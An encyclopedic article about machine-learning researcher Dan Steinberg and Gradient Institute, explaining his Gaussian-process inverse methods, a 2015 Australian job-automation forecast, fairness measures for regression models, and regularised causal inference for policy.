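# Dan Steinberg and Gradient Institute: fairness in regression, causal inference and AI governance

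## Steinberg's career and his Bayesian methods

Daniel (Dan) Steinberg is an Australian machine learning researcher who leads the Decisions & Statistical Learning team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. From 2019 to 2023 he was a Principal Researcher at Gradient Institute, where he worked on fairness in automated prediction and on causal studies for public policy. Gradient Institute is an independent Australian non-profit that works on the ethics, safety and governance of AI through research and advice to governments, companies and civil society groups. Its Chief Scientist, Tiberio Caetano, co-founded it in 2019, according to the Institute's profile of him.

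Steinberg came to the field through robotics. He took degrees in mechatronic engineering and in finance at the University of Sydney in 2008, and CSIRO dates his PhD there to July 2013. The university's underwater robots photographed the seafloor much faster than people could label the pictures, so he developed models that sort images into groups without labelled examples. On one survey of 10,000 photographs, his algorithm found six groups in a few seconds, and such groups roughly matched habitat types. He released libcluster, a C++ library of such clustering models. He worked at NICTA, a government-funded institute for information technology research, from 2013 to 2016, and at Data61, CSIRO's data science arm, from 2016 to 2019. He then joined Gradient Institute and later returned to CSIRO.

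In a CV from early 2022, Steinberg described the common thread of his research as using or developing models "to infer latent phenomena". These are things that nobody can observe directly, such as a rock layer underground or the effect of a pupil's well-being on later results. His current projects also fit this description. *Causal Discovery in the Real World* (Steinberg, 2026) describes algorithms that infer which variables cause which. He also builds generative models that propose new protein sequences, using each round of test results to guide the next proposals.

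### Penalties, priors and Gaussian processes

A regression model predicts a number, such as an insurance premium, while a classification model predicts a category, such as sand or reef. A probabilistic classifier gives a probability for each category instead of only the most likely category. In the simplest regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and fitting the model means choosing the weights that minimize the total squared error on past cases.

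That recipe goes wrong when there are many inputs, or when inputs rise and fall together. Two nearly identical inputs can take weights of +1,000 and −999 and fit the past about as well as weights of 0.5 each, and the first pair will then give wild predictions on new cases. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage such solutions. The commonest version, ridge regression, minimises

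Σ(y − w·x)² + λ Σw²

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, and λ the price of a large weight. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero. This biases them slightly, but they vary far less from one dataset to the next. Steinberg later relied on this trade in his causal studies: with many related background factors to adjust for, a regularised estimate can have less error than an unbiased one.

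Bayesian inference leads to the same formula. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before seeing the data, and a likelihood, the probability of the data given the unknowns. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after seeing the data. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance ω², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then the most probable weights are the ridge weights with λ = σ²/ω². The posterior also shows how uncertain the weights remain after seeing the data.

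A Gaussian process puts the prior on a whole function instead of a list of weights. The user picks a kernel, k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The correlation is usually strong for close inputs and almost zero for distant ones. The values at any finite set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Predictions come with an error band that is narrow near the observations and wide away from them. Exact calculation is slow for large datasets because it inverts a matrix with one row for each of the N observations. The computation grows with N³, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as much computation.

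Random features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2008, avoid this problem. The user draws D random frequencies from a distribution that matches the kernel and turns each input into a list of sines and cosines at those frequencies. The dot product of two such lists approximates k(x, x′). A Bayesian linear model on these lists therefore behaves much like a Gaussian process, but the size of the matrix to invert depends on D, which can be far smaller than N.

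### Working backwards from an effect to its cause

At NICTA Steinberg worked with geophysicists, physicists and ecologists, and much of what they needed was the solution of inverse problems. A geophysicist can calculate how long sound takes to bounce back from a rock layer at a known depth. In the field she has the echo times and wants the depths. In symbols,

y = g(f) + noise

where y is what she measures, f is the hidden function, and g is the known link from one to the other, the "forward model". Steinberg and Bonilla, in *Extended and Unscented Gaussian Processes* (2014), gave f a Gaussian process prior and looked for a way to compute its posterior for whatever g the user supplies, without a fresh derivation each time. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave the paper a spotlight presentation.

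If g is a straight line, the posterior is Gaussian and a formula gives it exactly. With a curved g, rescaling the posterior requires an integral over every possible f, in as many dimensions as there are measurements, and in general that integral has no closed form. Steinberg and Bonilla therefore used variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts that distribution to fit as well as it can. Theirs is a Gaussian q with mean m and covariance C, and the quantity to maximise is

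F = E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term, an average over q, rewards agreement with the measurements. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior and acts as a penalty, much like λΣw² in ridge regression.

One obstacle remains, because the first term contains the average of (y − g(f))² over q, and for most curved links that has no closed form either. Their answer was to replace g with a straight line near the current estimate, g(f) ≈ af + b, with a separate a and b for each measurement. The algorithm starts from a guess for m, fits the lines there, and solves the resulting linear problem:

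new m = KA(Λ + AKA)⁻¹(y − b)

Here K is the prior covariance, A contains the slopes and Λ contains the noise variances. The algorithm then fits new lines around the new m and repeats until m stops changing, taking smaller steps if a full step makes the fit worse. An outer loop tunes the kernel and the noise level.

The method has two versions, which choose the line differently. The extended Gaussian process uses the tangent to g at m, the first-order Taylor expansion, so it requires the derivative of g. The unscented Gaussian process evaluates g at three points, m and one point on either side at a distance set by the current uncertainty, and fits a least-squares line through the results. It doesn't need the derivative, so g can be a black box, such as a simulator, or a function with a jump in it.

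Steinberg and Bonilla demonstrated this with g(f) = 2 sign(f) + f³, which jumps from −2 to 2 at zero. Suppose the current estimate is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tangent there has a slope of 0.03, as though the measurement held almost no information about f. The three points (with spacing parameter κ = 0.5) fall at about −0.51, 0.1 and 0.71, on both sides of the jump, so the line fitted to them has a slope of about 3.7.

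Both methods come from engineering, where extended and unscented Kalman filters are used to track moving objects from noisy readings. *State Space Expectation Propagation* (2020) briefly describes both filters. Steinberg and Bonilla proved that a full step of their extended method is one step of the iterated extended Kalman filter. The match is only approximate for the unscented filter.

In the experiments, they drew hidden functions at 1,000 points, passed them through known links and added noise, then trained on 200 points at a time and tested on the other 800. The baseline was a 2009 variational method by Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau, which estimates the hard-to-compute average by sampling, here using 10,000 samples. The table gives the error in recovering the hidden function, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean.

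| Link g(f) | Unscented | Extended | Opper and Archambeau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f³ + f² + f | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| exp(f) | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| sin(f) | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| tanh(2f) | 0.157 | 0.187 | 0.160 |

In the first two columns, the unscented version, which doesn't use derivatives, performed essentially as well as the version that does. It did better for tanh, which flattens out at both ends.

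The lead over the baseline is less secure. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer noticed that the baseline scored worse than an ordinary Gaussian process even for the plain link g(f) = f, where its approximation should be exact. Steinberg and Bonilla replied that the baseline's kernel settings had been tuned less successfully, so the results in the table partly reflect differences in tuning. Another reviewer doubted that many of the differences were significant. They answered that on predictive density, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, only the tanh result was not significant. That is hard to accept for the cubic link, where the unscented method averaged −0.24 (lower is better) with a standard deviation of 1.73, against −0.15 for the baseline. They also conceded that they had no convergence guarantee for the unscented version, though it worked well in practice.

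They also tested the methods on classification, distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s in a standard set of scanned US postal digits. The unscented method misclassified 15 of the 773 test images (1.94 per cent) and the extended one 17 (2.20 per cent). A support vector machine, a widely used classifier, misclassified 18 (2.33 per cent), and the best of three purpose-built Gaussian process classifiers misclassified 19 (2.46 per cent). These small differences suggest that a general method performed about as well as specialised ones.

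Bonilla, Steinberg and Reid (2016), in *Extended and Unscented Kitchen Sinks*, replaced the Gaussian process with random features, so computation no longer grew with the cube of the number of data points. They also extended the method to handle several hidden functions and outputs at once. Trained on the 60,000 MNIST images with 2,000 features, it classified the ten digits in the test set with 3.81 per cent error, when the best methods had under 1 per cent. It also estimated rock layer depths and sound speeds from a seismic survey in Victoria, in broad agreement with a much slower sampling method. Researchers still combine linearisation with random features. In *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026), a repeatedly refitted linearisation gave the best predictions on a random-feature classification task, but required substantially more computation than simpler approximations.

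### Software for maps and large datasets

Steinberg also created revrand (2016), an open-source Python library that implements these methods. It fits Bayesian linear models on random features, giving analysts predictions and error bands similar to those of a Gaussian process on datasets too large for the exact calculation. It also handles outcomes with non-Gaussian noise.

Steinberg was one of the main creators of Aboleth (2017), software for people who build their own models in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. It provides components for approximate Gaussian processes, including stacked ones, and for Bayesian neural networks, in which each connection has a probability distribution over weights instead of a single weight.

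Landshark (2018) makes maps from measurements at scattered points, such as the concentration of an element in soil samples, and images that cover the whole region, such as satellite or geophysical data. It learns the relation between the two and predicts the measured quantity at every cell of the grid, streaming the data in pieces when they do not fit in memory. Landshark grew out of Data61's mapping work. Steinberg says his team predicted mineral concentrations and the depth of cover with Geoscience Australia and CSIRO's minerals group, and drew national soil maps with CSIRO's agriculture group.

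### The 2015 forecast about Australian jobs

While at NICTA, Steinberg also co-wrote a forecast that reached a much wider public. It estimated how many Australian jobs were susceptible to automation within 10 to 15 years (Durrant-Whyte, McCalman, O'Callaghan et al., 2015). The Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a membership organisation, published it in *Australia's future workforce?* in June 2015. Two of the co-authors, Simon O'Callaghan and Alistair Reid, later wrote a paper on fairness with Steinberg.

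The NICTA team adapted a well-known study of the United States by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who had described 702 occupations by nine features and labelled some of them as automatable or not. The team translated the features into Australian job codes, averaging them where several American jobs matched one Australian job. They trained a probabilistic classifier on the American labels, ran it on the Australian occupations and weighted the results by employment in November 2014. Jobs with a probability of automation of at least 0.7 made up 39.6 per cent of the total, which gave the headline figure of 40 per cent. Another 18.4 per cent had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 41.6 per cent were below 0.3. Administration and sales jobs looked most exposed, as did mining regions in Western Australia and Queensland.

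Given one job labelled automatable and one not, the classifier ranked them correctly about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the original study's classifier. But this measures agreement with labels based on Frey and Osborne's opinion of where technology was heading, which Durrant-Whyte and colleagues themselves called subjective. They also warned that the figures did not account for new jobs.

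CEDA's press release, *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years* (2015), left out most of that caution and replaced "susceptible" with "gone". Its number is also hard to reconcile with the chapter, since 39.6 per cent of the chapter's 11.64 million jobs is about 4.6 million.

The forecast period runs from mid-2025 to mid-2030. *Australian Employment Falls 43,500 While Trend Employment Adds 7,200* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that employment stood at 14.74 million in October 2026, about 27 per cent above the chapter's count. So far, there has been no net loss of five million jobs. This does not refute the claim about susceptibility to automation, because a job can be automatable and still exist, and new jobs can replace lost ones.

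Evidence by occupation is a better test. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government advisory body, reported in *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) that generative AI was more likely to assist workers than to replace them, and that the potential for replacement was concentrated in clerical and administrative work. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), found that between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. In DEWR's model, employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure was about 2 per cent below its earlier trend. The estimate was not statistically significant under two other measures of exposure, and many of the exposed clerical jobs were already in decline before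 ChatGPT.

The 2015 ranking has held up better than the 2015 quantity, though the ranking was also imperfect. Durrant-Whyte and colleagues expected jobs in the technical professions to remain, but programmers are now among the most exposed workers, along with clerks, as Global Government Forum reported in *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk of losing jobs to AI*. Drivers are among the least exposed, but DEWR's measure covers generative AI and excludes self-driving vehicles, so it doesn't test the forecast for mining regions.

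More than three years of the forecast period remain, and DEWR's data stop in February 2026, when unemployment was 4.2 per cent. The Australian Bureau of Statistics reported in *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026) that the rate had reached 4.9 per cent by October, the highest since October 2021. The national rate alone is not enough to distinguish the effects of automation from those of an ordinary downturn.

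## Measuring and enforcing fairness when a model predicts a number

Most early research on algorithmic fairness dealt with classification, such as deciding who gets bail or a loan. But many decisions set an amount, like a credit limit, a benefit payment or an insurance premium. At Gradient Institute, Steinberg concentrated on the regression models used for these decisions. Their fairness is harder to measure than that of classification models, and their predictions are harder to adjust.

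Suppose an insurer trains a model to predict how much each customer will claim next year, and charges a premium to match. Call the prediction, or score, S. The true value Y is what the customer goes on to claim. The protected attribute A is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the insurer should not treat people unfairly. Here it is sex. Three criteria cover most of what people mean by fairness between groups:

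- Independence requires S to be unrelated to A. Women and men face the same range of premiums, whatever they later claim.
- Separation requires S to be unrelated to A given Y. Among customers who go on to claim $1,000, women and men faced the same range of premiums.
- Sufficiency requires Y to be unrelated to A given S. Among customers who pay $1,000, women and men go on to make similar claims.

Each criterion addresses a different complaint. If a woman pays more than a man who costs the insurer just as little, her complaint is about separation. If women claim less on average than men who pay the same premium, the complaint is about sufficiency.

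When S and Y are categories, an analyst can check these criteria by counting. If a bank approves 80 of 100 men who would have repaid but only 60 of 100 such women, separation fails. Counting doesn't work when S and Y are continuous, because a dataset may not contain two customers who claimed exactly $1,043.17, let alone enough of each sex to compare. The analyst instead needs conditional densities, in this case the distribution of premiums for each sex at each level of claims, which are hard to estimate directly.

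Comparing group averages is one shortcut, but it misses some harm. Suppose men who claim $1,000 pay between $950 and $1,050, while women who claim $1,000 pay between $500 and $1,500. Both groups pay $1,000 on average, but many of the women pay hundreds of dollars too much, and it doesn't help them that other women pay too little. In the 1960s and 1970s, research on bias in tests and hiring used correlations between score, true value and group. Those correlations capture the three criteria only if the variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution.

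### Guessing the group from the score

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, found a way around the densities. Their paper, from January 2020, starts with the ratio that independence requires to equal 1 at every score:

P(S | A=1) / P(S | A=0)

Bayes' rule says that P(S | A) = P(A | S) P(S) / P(A). Substituting this into the top and bottom of the ratio cancels P(S), the awkward density, and leaves

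[P(A=1 | S) / P(A=0 | S)] × [P(A=0) / P(A=1)]

The second bracket only requires counting the people in each group. The first is the odds that a person with score S belongs to group 1, which any probabilistic classifier can estimate. So the analyst trains a model, separate from the one under test, to predict people's sex from their premiums. Say half the customers are women and the classifier gives a 75 per cent chance that someone paying $1,200 is a woman. The odds are 3 to 1 and the base odds are 1 to 1, so premiums of $1,200 are three times as common among women as among men.

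The other two criteria work the same way. For separation, the ratio is the odds of group membership given both Y and S, divided by the odds given Y alone. For sufficiency, the same odds are divided by the odds given S alone. Three classifiers are enough to measure all three criteria, and they can be trained using only the scores, the true values and the groups. An auditor can therefore apply the method to a secret model or to decisions that people made by hand.

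To get one number per criterion, the analyst averages the ratio over everyone in the data. Steinberg and colleagues listed some problems with this average. A single person can dominate it if the classifier puts their chance of being in group 0 close to zero. It has no obvious maximum, so it's hard to say how bad a value of 5 is. It's also awkward to use with more than two groups, because each pair needs its own ratio.

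They therefore offered a second version based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another. For independence the estimate is

I(S; A) ≈ (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / p(aᵢ)]

where ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to person i's actual group, and p(aᵢ) is that group's share of the data. If the score is no help in guessing the group, the two are equal and every logarithm is zero. Dividing by the entropy of A, which measures how uncertain a person's group is before anyone looks at the score, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, the score gives the group away completely. The versions for separation and sufficiency compare the classifier that uses both Y and S with the one that uses Y or S alone, and divide by the uncertainty about A that remains given Y or S.

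Steinberg and colleagues tried this on simulated data. They drew 1,000 true values evenly between −10 and 10, assigned about 70 per cent of the cases to one group, and made mock predictions by adding Gaussian noise to the true values. Then they introduced one difference between the groups at a time.

| Difference between the groups | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
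| None | −.003 | −.006 | −.006 |
| Average score | .271 | .890 | .847 |
| Average true value | −.015 | .841 | .898 |
| Spread of scores | .082 | .324 | .258 |

The slightly negative values are artefacts of estimation. The scores in the third row satisfy independence, but the other two measures are close to their maximum. This is like an insurer charging women and men the same premiums even though one group claims far less.

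In the last row, one group's scores scatter more widely around the true values than the other's, a difference that averages miss. Independence is only mildly violated, because the true values already cover a wide range and the extra scatter shows up mainly in extreme scores. A classifier that uses both Y and S identifies the group much better, since a large gap between them in either direction suggests the group with the noisier predictions. Detecting gaps in both directions requires a non-linear classifier. They used logistic regression on random features, the technique Steinberg had used to approximate Gaussian processes.

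### Why enforcing separation broke sufficiency

The January paper also tracked the three measures as a model trained on real data became fairer by one of them. The Communities and Crime dataset records violent crimes reported in 1,994 American communities, with 128 demographic features for each. Steinberg and colleagues treated majority-Black communities as the protected group. They trained a linear model to predict crime, using a penalty that Richard Berk and colleagues proposed in 2017. The penalty encourages a narrow form of separation, in which communities with the same true crime rate get the same average prediction regardless of race.

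With a small penalty, the model violated separation because it predicted more crime in Black communities than in other communities with equal recorded crime. It nearly satisfied sufficiency, although it wasn't trained to. This is expected of an accurate model, because its predictions already contain most of the information about crime that race could provide.

As the weight on the penalty grew, predictions moved towards the overall mean. Separation and independence improved, but accuracy fell. Sufficiency then failed because communities with the same predicted crime rate had true rates that differed by race.

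A better algorithm would not have removed this conflict. Separation means that P(A | Y, S) = P(A | Y), so the score doesn't help you guess the group once you know the true value. Sufficiency means that P(A | Y, S) = P(A | S). If both hold, then P(A | Y) = P(A | S) for every pair of Y and S that can occur. If predictions are noisy enough that any true value can occur with any score, P(A | Y) must be the same for every Y, because P(A | S) doesn't change when S is fixed and Y varies. The two groups then have identical distributions of true values. When the distributions differ, as in the crime data, someone has to choose which criterion to give up. A perfect predictor would satisfy both criteria, but none exists for crime or insurance claims.

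The same experiment gave a reason to prefer mutual information. Separation appeared to be achieved at a lower penalty when measured by the averaged ratio than when measured by mutual information. The researchers found that a model could be clearly unfair to both groups by equal amounts and still look fair on average. They also found mutual information more numerically stable and easier to interpret.

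### Turning the measure into a training penalty

Measuring unfairness after the fact leaves the model as it was. In February 2020 a larger team at the Institute put the measure inside the training objective. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, started from ordinary ridge regression and added a third term. For separation, the model minimises

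(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ Σw² + γ (1/n) Σ log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ)

The new term is large when the classifier predicts people's groups well, so minimising it favours scores that make the group hard to predict. The weight γ sets how heavily unfairness counts relative to error. For independence, the classifier uses only S. For sufficiency, the penalty is the separation term minus the independence term.

The trouble is that the classifier depends on the scores, and the scores change at every step of training. Ordinary logistic regression would need its own iterative fit each time, a loop inside a loop. Steinberg and colleagues replaced it with a least-squares classifier, which codes group membership as 0 or 1 and fits it by ridge regression. Its weights have an exact formula:

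Ψ = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ Φᵀ G

Here Φ holds the classifier's inputs for every person, G holds the group codes, and κ is the ridge penalty. The raw outputs can be negative, so a smooth function makes them positive and a final rescaling makes them add up to 1. Each training step computes the scores, solves for Ψ, calculates the fairness penalty, and adjusts the regression weights along the gradient. Because Ψ is given by a formula, the software can differentiate through it, so the gradient includes how the refitted classifier would respond to new scores.

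The amount of computation grows in proportion to n, the number of people. For Berk's penalties, which compare pairs of people from different groups, it grows with n², so ten times the data requires about a hundred times the computation. Timing tests on the law school data agreed with this.

Steinberg and colleagues used the same linear model for every method and changed only the fairness penalty. They tested two versions of their classifier, a linear one and a quadratic one that also uses squares and products of its inputs. They compared these with two of Berk's penalties: a "group" penalty, which allows errors within a group to cancel out, and an "individual" penalty, which doesn't.

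On the crime data, the quadratic version lost the least accuracy for a given gain in independence or separation. Berk's group penalty came close at some settings but never fully satisfied either criterion, and at high weights it moved away from separation again. The comparison is not quite fair to Berk's penalties, because they do not target these exact criteria.

The linear version failed on the crime data. Steinberg and colleagues blamed the classifier's limited capacity, which biased its estimate of how much the scores revealed about race. Training can reduce such a penalty while leaving patterns that a better classifier would detect. The linear version mostly worked on the law school data, where the task was to predict students' grades and race was again the protected attribute. For that test, the team used 5,000 of the more than 20,000 students to keep the search over settings manageable.

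They also checked the fast estimate against 100 simulated cases in which they could compute the true mutual information very precisely. The estimate was reasonably accurate, but less so than the most computationally intensive methods. On the two real datasets, replacing the quadratic least-squares classifier with full logistic regression on the same features gave equivalent results but took longer.

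They left sufficiency out of the comparison, on the grounds that the unpenalised linear models already satisfied it. That is a good reason not to test a sufficiency penalty. But the January paper had shown, on the same crime data, that sufficiency could fail as separation improved. Reporting sufficiency for the penalised models would have shown how much of it was lost as separation improved.

### Independent tests

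Four years later, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, a team from universities in Texas and Saudi Arabia, asked whether different measures of the same criterion agree on which models are fairer. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks* (2024), they trained 22 models, from random forests to neural networks, on each of three tasks: predicting law school grades, community crime and insurance costs. The protected attribute was race in the first two and gender in the third. They scored every model for independence using the averaged ratio from the January paper and three other measures. The table gives the rank correlation between the ratio and each of the other measures, where 1 means the same ranking of models and 0 means no relation.

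| Rival measure of independence | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treating the score as many categories | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between groups | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Rényi maximum correlation | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Average agreement fell from about 0.95 on the law school data to 0.36 on the insurance data. Separation had only one alternative measure for comparison, and the correlations were 0.86, 0.64 and −0.17.

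Disagreement between the measures doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. If the insurance models were all about equally fair to women and men, any ranking of them would be mostly noise. But on insurance only the ratio disagreed with the rest. The other three measures still correlated with one another, at between 0.57 and 0.90, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

In a follow-up study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) kept the models and datasets and changed only the classifier that guesses the group. The results changed little when they replaced plain logistic regression with two regularised versions of it, as expected with only one or two inputs, but changed a lot when they used a non-linear classifier with a Gaussian kernel. For independence, the correlation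 between the two sets of results was 0.84 on law school, 0.11 on crime and −0.49 on insurance. A negative correlation means that models which looked fairer with one classifier tended to look less fair with the other.

Part of the explanation is that odds grow rapidly as a probability approaches 1. If the classifier's probability for one person rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the odds go from 999 to 9,999, and that person's ratio becomes about ten times larger. For one model on the crime data, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999, and the averaged ratio was 79.78. Capping probabilities at 0.999 reduced it to 46.17, capping at 0.99 to 8.19, and capping at 0.9 to 0.94. A ratio of 1 means perfectly fair, so the same predictions were rated anywhere from extremely unfair to roughly fair depending on the cap.

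Almajed and colleagues then built 40 synthetic datasets in which they could calculate the true ratio. As the groups moved apart, the correlation between the true ratio and a polynomial-kernel classifier's estimates fell from 0.95 to −0.21. For plain logistic regression, it stayed at 0.96 or above, but the data suited that method because both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a case in which logistic regression has exactly the right form. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 restored most of the agreement between classifiers on the synthetic data, but on the real datasets it sometimes helped, sometimes did nothing and sometimes made things worse.

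The January 2020 paper had already warned that its measures were sensitive to the choice of classifier, and that poor predictions of A could mean either that the score was fair or that the classifier was badly chosen. It also warned that a single case could dominate the ratio. The later studies show how serious both problems are in practice, which is a good reason not to use the averaged ratio to rank models.

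Neither study tested the mutual information version, which Steinberg and colleagues had preferred. It should be much less affected by the arithmetic problem, because it averages logarithms of probabilities. Moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 for a person's actual group adds only 0.0009 to that person's term. For independence, there is also a principled reason to choose the classifier that predicts the group best on data it has not seen, since an imperfect classifier can only lower the estimate on average. Separation and sufficiency have no such guarantee, because their estimates subtract one classifier's performance from another's and the errors can go either way. Classifier choice can still matter for mutual information, as it did when the linear penalty failed on the crime data. The preferred version may well be more robust, but testing that would require rerunning the 2025 experiment with it.

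### Use in software

The choice of version matters because analysts can now run these checks with a line of code. *dalex* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues, 2020) is a Python package from Warsaw for explaining models and checking their fairness. A later release added checks for regression, and Almajed and colleagues list dalex alongside the January paper as using the density-ratio approach.

Wiśniewski and Biecek maintain a sister package for the language R, described in *Package fairmodels* (2025). Its help page, *fairness_check_regression*, credits Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan and describes the approach as "experimental". According to that page, values close to 1 are better, and the default boundary is 0.8. The source code, *Regression metrics*, computes the averaged ratio using plain logistic regression without random features. It evaluates the classifier on the data used to fit it,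 whereas the January paper used held-out data.

A classifier this simple cannot detect the unequal spread that motivated the method. It can learn that women tend to have higher or lower premiums than men, but not that their premiums tend to be further from the true cost in both directions. If the two groups have the same average premium and the same average claims, the best-fitting linear classifier gives both inputs zero weight and predicts the base rate for everyone, so all three ratios equal 1. An insurer that priced men correctly but overcharged half its female customers by $500 and undercharged the other half by $500 would therefore pass.

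## Estimating causal effects for public policy

An insurer needs a good forecast of next year's claims to set premiums, but a government considering a policy change needs to estimate the effect of that change, which a good forecast doesn't provide. Steinberg and Finn Lattimore, a colleague at Gradient Institute, wrote about this difference in 2021. Lattimore has also worked with David Rohde on causal inference with Bayes' rule.

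Steinberg and Lattimore, in *Machine learning as a tool for evidence-based policy*, used schools as their example. Suppose students with less experienced teachers get lower test scores. That is enough to help predict scores, but it doesn't follow that sending experienced teachers to a school would raise them. Junior teachers have less choice about where they work, so they often start in disadvantaged areas, where students score lower for other reasons. Assigning teachers at random would settle the question, but it would be expensive and controversial. The alternative is to use existing records and a model such as

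Y = αZ + βX + ε

Z is the treatment (a teacher's experience), Y is the outcome (a test score) and ε is unrelated noise. X is a confounder, a common cause of Z and Y (the student's demographic background). The causal effect is α, the change in Y if someone raises Z by one unit and leaves X unchanged.

Say α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, and X is higher by 0.6 on average for each extra unit of Z. An analyst who leaves X out will estimate the effect of experience as

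0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

A slope of 0.5 is right for predicting a class's scores if experience is all the analyst knows about the class. But it is two and a half times the causal effect, which is the quantity policymakers need. A bigger dataset would make the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

Including X recovers the 0.2 only under some assumptions. The analyst must have measured every confounder. Comparable people must appear at every level of treatment, so some disadvantaged students must have experienced teachers and some advantaged students must have new ones. The equation must also have the right form. If background affects scores along a curve and the model uses a straight line, the estimate of α can absorb part of the error. An analyst can check the data for comparable students and, to some extent, for curves, but can't use it to confirm that the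 list of confounders is complete. That judgment depends on what people know about schools.

### When a biased estimate is better

The most obvious benefit of machine learning is that flexible models can learn curves and interactions that an analyst would otherwise have to write into the equation by hand. Steinberg and Lattimore also argued that it helps when there are many overlapping confounders.

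Analysts capture demographic background through many variables, such as income, parents' education, occupation and health, which largely repeat one another. Ordinary least squares, the classical method with no penalty on large weights, is unstable with such inputs, so the estimate of α may change greatly if a few people in the sample are replaced. The variance of the estimates is proportional to (WᵀW)⁻¹, where W is the table of treatment and confounder values, and overlapping columns can make entries of that inverse very large.

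The traditional remedy is to keep only the controls that overlap least, but this risks discarding a real confounder. It can also make the result look more certain than it is, because the usual standard error formula doesn't account for the decision to drop controls.

Steinberg and Lattimore proposed keeping the control variables and adding regularisation. Regularisation biases the estimate, but it can reduce the variance enough to lower the average squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For example, an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.15 has an average squared error of 0.0225, while an estimate with a bias of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08 has an average squared error of 0.0089.

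They demonstrated this with a simulation of 500 people in which the true effect was 0.2, every relationship was linear, and the number of confounders rose from 50 to 300. The confounders came from a small set of underlying factors, which random features expanded into many overlapping columns, so each new column added less information than the one before. They compared ordinary least squares, ridge regression, lasso (which sets some weights to exactly zero) and two-stage ridge regression. As the number of confounders rose, ordinary least squares got worse at predicting new outcomes, while the regularised methods continued to do well. Its estimates of the causal effect also tended to have more error than those of the regularised methods, even though it was unbiased.

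Steinberg and Lattimore designed the simulation so that regularisation would matter, and they gave every method all the confounders. The simulation therefore shows that the trade can be worthwhile, but not how often it is in real policy data.

Plain ridge regression is also flawed here, because its penalty can let part of the confounding back in. If the penalty shrinks β from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example above, some of the effect of background is left unexplained and is partly attributed to experience. Even with no penalty on α itself, the estimate becomes 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.32.

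Two-stage ridge regression, which Hahn and colleagues published in 2018, reduces this problem. It begins by predicting the treatment from the confounders, which gives a predicted experience Ẑ for each student's teacher. It then fits

Y = α(Z − Ẑ) + γX + ε

with a penalty on γ but none on α. The difference Z − Ẑ is the part of a teacher's experience that background doesn't predict. Since it has little relation to X, shrinking γ leaves little for α to absorb. Gradient Institute released the code as twostageridge.

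Steinberg and Lattimore warned that regularisation can bias causal estimates in counter-intuitive ways, and that flexible models can fail in ways an inexperienced analyst won't notice. They said classical methods are still the right choice in many settings, and at the Institute they typically ran classical and flexible models side by side.

### Student well-being and test scores

Gradient Institute had a practical use for these methods. Its case study *ACT Education Directorate* describes work with the education department of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) on what drives student outcomes, including whether students' well-being affects their reading and numeracy.

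Steinberg co-authored *Youth well-being predicts later academic success* (Cárdenas, Lattimore and colleagues, 2022), which addressed that question using data on about 3,400 students at 19 high schools in an unnamed Australian state or territory. In grade 8, the students answered a survey on depression, anxiety and positive feelings. Seven to eight months later, in grade 9, they sat NAPLAN, the national standardised test. The researchers combined the three survey measures into a well-being index and also tested each one separately.

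They adjusted for 40 factors, including parents' education and occupation, the school's socioeconomic level, teachers' experience and, most usefully, each student's own NAPLAN score from grade 7. The factors became 141 columns after they split categories into yes/no variables and added markers for missing answers.

They fitted five models. Three assumed a straight-line effect of well-being: a fully linear Bayesian ridge regression, a two-stage ridge regression that allowed curved effects of the controls, and double machine learning, which generalises the two-stage method by using flexible models in both stages. The other two, a kernel regression and boosted decision trees, could fit curved effects for all variables. The estimates below are from the two-stage ridge regression, in standard deviations of the test score per standard deviation of the treatment.

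| Treatment and outcome | Effect | 95% interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-being, numeracy | .033 | .005 to .061 | .020 |
| Well-being, reading | .020 | −.011 to .051 | .200 |
| Depression, numeracy | −.045 | −.072 to −.018 | .001 |
| Depression, reading | −.033 | −.062 to −.003 | .028 |

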